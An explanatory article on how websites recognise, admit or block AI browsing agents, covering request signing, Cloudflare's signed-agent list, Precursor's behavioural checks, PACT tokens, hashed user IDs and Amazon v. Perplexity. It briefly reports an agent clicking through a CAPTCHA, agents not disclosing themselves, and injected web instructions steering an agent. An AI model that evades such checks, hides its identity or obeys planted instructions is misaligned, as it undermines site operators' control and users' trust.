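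One example is the signed request that ChatGPT Agent sent on 4 August 2025. Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT agent's user-agent*, at first thought ChatGPT was being dishonest, because its user-agent header matched Chrome on a Mac. Another header gave the operating system as Linux, which would have undermined any disguise. The request also included a Signature-Agent header naming chatgpt.com, a signature, and a list of what the signature covered.

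The signature covered the website's domain, the type of request, the path of the page and the Signature-Agent header, so a copy would not work on a request for a different page. It expired exactly one hour after it was created. Within that hour, a site could still block copies by recording the random string sent with each signature and rejecting any request that repeated one.

The signature did not cover the user-agent header, which on its own made the agent look like a person using a Mac. A website operator who checked the signature could be confident that the request came from OpenAI.

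### What a signature can't prove

A valid signature shows that the sender had OpenAI's private key, which in practice means that OpenAI runs the agent. It doesn't show which user gave the instructions, so requests made for a ticket tout and for a fan would carry the same company's signature. It also doesn't guarantee good conduct, because an agent following malicious instructions hidden in a web page would still sign its requests correctly.

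Bot operators can also create new keys for free. In a Hacker News thread about Web Bot Auth, reproduced on the site frontpage, a commenter called sneak pointed out that a bad bot can simply change its key after a site bans it. Signatures therefore help a site admit agents it already trusts, but they are of little use for keeping a list of bad ones. They also give a site almost no reason to admit an agent from an unknown operator, even an honest one.

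Someone has to decide which operators deserve trust, and many websites leave much of that work to Cloudflare.

### Signed agents and allowlisting

Cloudflare already had a list of "verified bots", many of which do one repetitive job for the company that owns them, such as collecting pages for a search engine. In August 2025, it added a category called "signed agents" for agents that generally take their directions from end users. To qualify, an agent must also sign its requests through Web Bot Auth and comply with Cloudflare's policy. The first group included ChatGPT Agent; Goose, an open-source agent from the company Block; and Browserbase and Anchor Browser, two services that provide remote browsers.

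A website could recognise an agent and still block it. Even though Cloudflare's own remote browser service also signed its requests, Cloudflare always gave it a bot score of 1, which means the traffic is almost certainly automated. The new category made it easier for site owners to make an exception for such traffic.

The agent's successor, ChatGPT Work, still signs its requests as chatgpt.com. As of late November 2026, OpenAI's instructions for admitting it depend on which company protects or hosts the site.

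| Service | Name the site owner will see | How to let the agent in |
|---|---|---|
| Akamai | ChatGPT Agent | Create a custom bot category, add the agent to it, then set the category to Allow in the site's security policy |
| Cloudflare | "dots, OpenAI", or "ChatGPT Operator" in firewall rules | Set the agent to Allow in a menu, or write a firewall rule |
| HUMAN | ChatGPT Agent | Switch on the agent's entry and select Allow |
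| Vercel | ChatGPT Agent | Nothing |

All four services check the signatures automatically, but their default settings differ. A shop hosted on Vercel may admit the agent without its owner having considered it, while one behind Akamai may turn away an agent whose business the owner would have welcomed. An owner who searches Cloudflare's firewall rules for "ChatGPT Work" could also easily miss the agent's entry, which is still named after Operator.

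A permitted agent can also look like any other unsigned bot if a server between it and the site's firewall strips out the agent's signature headers.

### Watching the visitors that don't sign

Most unwanted bots will never sign their requests, and some legitimate agents can't easily do so either. OpenAI can guard a private key on its own servers, but a company whose agent runs on customers' computers can't safely put the same key on all of them, because a customer could extract it.

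Cloudflare's Precursor system keeps assessing these visitors after they get in. It launched in July 2026, and *Introducing Precursor* (Elmore and Wolters) describes it as an optional complement to Turnstile. Precursor adds a script to a website's pages that records pointer movements, typing rhythm and whether the page is visible, and sends this data to Cloudflare at regular intervals.

Cloudflare's system then looks for contradictions, such as key presses when no text field is selected. It also looks for signs of a human body. People often move a mouse in an arc because the wrist pivots, and even the steadiest hand trembles slightly. A bot may fake this for a few seconds, but Elmore and Wolters argue that faking it for a whole visit is much harder. Reloading the page doesn't help the bot, because the system keeps the evidence it has already collected.

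Site owners can run Precursor in two modes. According to Cloudflare, its findings don't affect a visitor's bot score in Monitor mode, but they can lead to extra challenges in Armed mode. Verdict reported the launch as "general availability", but Elmore and Wolters wrote that Precursor was still rolling out and would be free until its general release later in the year. Their account is probably more reliable, since they were announcing their own company's product.

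Precursor considerably reduces visitors' privacy. CyberInsider called it a significant expansion of monitoring because Cloudflare adds the script to every HTML page of a participating site. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the script also logs clipboard activity. Elmore and Wolters say that it records the timing of key presses but not the keys themselves, and that Cloudflare does not tie the results to user accounts or lasting profiles. Visitors will find it hard to check any of this because Cloudflare deliberately obfuscates the script.

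Precursor could also be unfair to people who control a computer by voice or whose hands shake badly. And it can't fully separate permitted agents from unwanted bots, because a shopper's agent and a scraper may look equally automated.

### Having another website vouch for the visitor

In June 2026, Cloudflare said it was developing a protocol called Private Access Control Tokens, or PACT, with Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Shopify. According to TechSpot's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Edge, and Firefox to tackle bot traffic*, a website that knows a person well would give their browser anonymous tokens. The browser could then show another site a token as evidence that the visit came from a person or an agent acting for one.

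For example, a shop might vouch for a customer of ten years when they first visit a forum. The forum would not learn who the customer was, and neither site would learn where else the customer had been. Turnstile's similarly named Private Access Tokens rely on Apple to vouch for a device, so PACT would come closer to showing whether a person is involved.

PACT was still a proposal when Cloudflare announced it, and the partners planned to submit it for standardisation. They had not settled who would be allowed to vouch for people. TechSpot noted that it was unclear what "strong knowledge of personhood" would mean in practice, and that the criteria could make some browsers less likely to receive tokens. People who avoid accounts, often for privacy, might also struggle to find a site that could vouch for them.

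### Blocking one user of a shared agent

Even if a website knows that a request comes from OpenAI's agent, it may not know which of the agent's users is causing trouble. Cloudflare has acknowledged that blocking the source, its usual response to an attack, could shut out everyone on the same agent platform, including honest users.

Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), published on 5 November, proposes that a website and its user should keep the same relationship and responsibilities when an agent comes between them. A shop should be able to recognise a loyal customer or refuse an abusive one as if they had come in person. Cloudflare also wants the company running the agent to be accountable, since agents can work around the clock and do many things at once. Rijo (2026) describes the proposal in detail in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare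 argues*.

The main practical tool is a "Hashed User ID". Hashing turns data, such as an account number, into a string of characters that is hard to reverse. The same account always produces the same string, so a website can block one user without knowing their name or blocking anyone else. Cloudflare's customers could use this straight away. They could also see which agents were visiting and block some agents only on pages with ads. Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (2026) had introduced visibility and access controls for such agents the day before.

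A hashed ID can still be used to track a person. If an agent company sent the same one to every website, the sites could combine their records of what that person does online. Using a different ID for each site would largely prevent this, although each site could still recognize the person on later visits.

The wider proposal is at an early stage. Cloudflare announced a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition to take the work to standards bodies, including the Internet Engineering Task Force, but Rijo noted that Cloudflare had not named its members. The proposal mainly concerns agents that run on remote computers, as ChatGPT Agent did.

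Cloudflare argues that websites will no longer be able to turn agents away once most traffic comes from them, but it didn't say what share comes from them now. TechSpot reported in June that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said bots made up around 56 percent of internet traffic. That figure includes bots of every kind, and most of them may not be acting for someone who wants to buy something.

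### Should an agent count as its user?

All of these systems help websites enforce their decisions about agents. People disagree about how far those decisions should be up to the websites.

In the Hacker News thread *OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent casually clicks through "I am not a robot" verification*, a commenter called theptip wrote, "As a user I want the agent to be my full proxy," but added that a website operator doesn't want "a mob of bots draining my resources". Another commenter, senko, thought that an agent under one person's control should make no difference to a site, unless the site wants to show that person ads. Senko contrasted something like a single hotel booking with a bot that scrapes all the available accommodation.

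But site owners have other reasons to object. One commenter ran a small game website with about one genuine visitor a week. When it suddenly began to receive hundreds of sign-ups a day from random email addresses, the owner added a Cloudflare CAPTCHA. Another commenter pointed out that each flight search can cost a travel site money, and that the operator of a public register might willingly give out one company's phone number but not the number of every bakery in New York. An agent can make a thousand such searches for one person as easily as it makes one. So whether a website should have to serve an agent doesn't depend only on whether the agent has a real user.

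Others are more worried about Cloudflare itself, which handles traffic for more than a fifth of the web. In the thread about Web Bot Auth, one commenter accused it of wanting to be "the central chokepoint for agents". Defenders replied that website owners choose to use Cloudflare and often badly need it. One said that a year of its bot blocking had ended their trouble with abusive traffic without blocking legitimate people. Another commenter asked how they could be sure that no legitimate people had been blocked.

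The signing method is open, so any website can check a signature without Cloudflare's help, but Cloudflare controls the approved list. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* points out that applicants must meet Cloudflare's policy and a minimum volume of traffic, and that Cloudflare removes them if they become inactive. An agent with few users could therefore struggle to get access to websites, which would make it harder to attract more users. Search Engine Journal raised a related concern about PACT, which it expected to give Cloudflare more control over the infrastructure for AI agents.

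A website that blocks all agents may shut out some disabled people altogether. An agent could be the easiest way to use the site for someone who can't see a picture puzzle or hold down a button. In the thread about the July episode, a user who had needed up to ten attempts at some CAPTCHAs feared losing access to parts of the web as they got older, and guessed that others already had.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

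A US court case has tested part of this dispute. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a browser whose built-in assistant can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026) reports that Amazon complained, among other things, that Comet did not disclose when its agent was doing the shopping.

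In March 2026, a district court temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon accounts. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned that order on 4 August. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), it was the first federal appeals court to consider how the hacking law applies to AI agents. The judges held that Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claims because it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", as quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

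Their reasoning depended on how Comet works, which *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes. The browser runs on the user's computer and requests pages from Amazon like any other browser. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, but those servers never contact Amazon's directly. The digital-rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the conclusion that users, not Perplexity, operate the tool.

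The court did not decide whether agents have to identify themselves. Under its reasoning, disclosure hardly matters to the hacking claims, because Perplexity can't have secretly accessed Amazon's computers if it never accessed them. Amazon can still set rules for agents in its terms of service. But an agent that identifies itself is easier to block, so a company that expects a refusal has a reason not to sign its agent's requests.

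ChatGPT Agent might not have had the same protection. Its browser ran on a computer that OpenAI provided, so OpenAI's machines did contact the websites. A court could still decide that the user, rather than OpenAI, gained access, but it would need a different argument. The judges also limited their ruling to the facts before them, as Retail Insight Network reported, and sent the case back to the district court.

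On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit left its decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Later that month, Amazon filed an amended complaint alleging that Perplexity told the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). If the statement was about whether those servers contact Amazon's, the allegation could undermine the August ruling. Amazon has also blocked Muse, Meta's agent, from its store.
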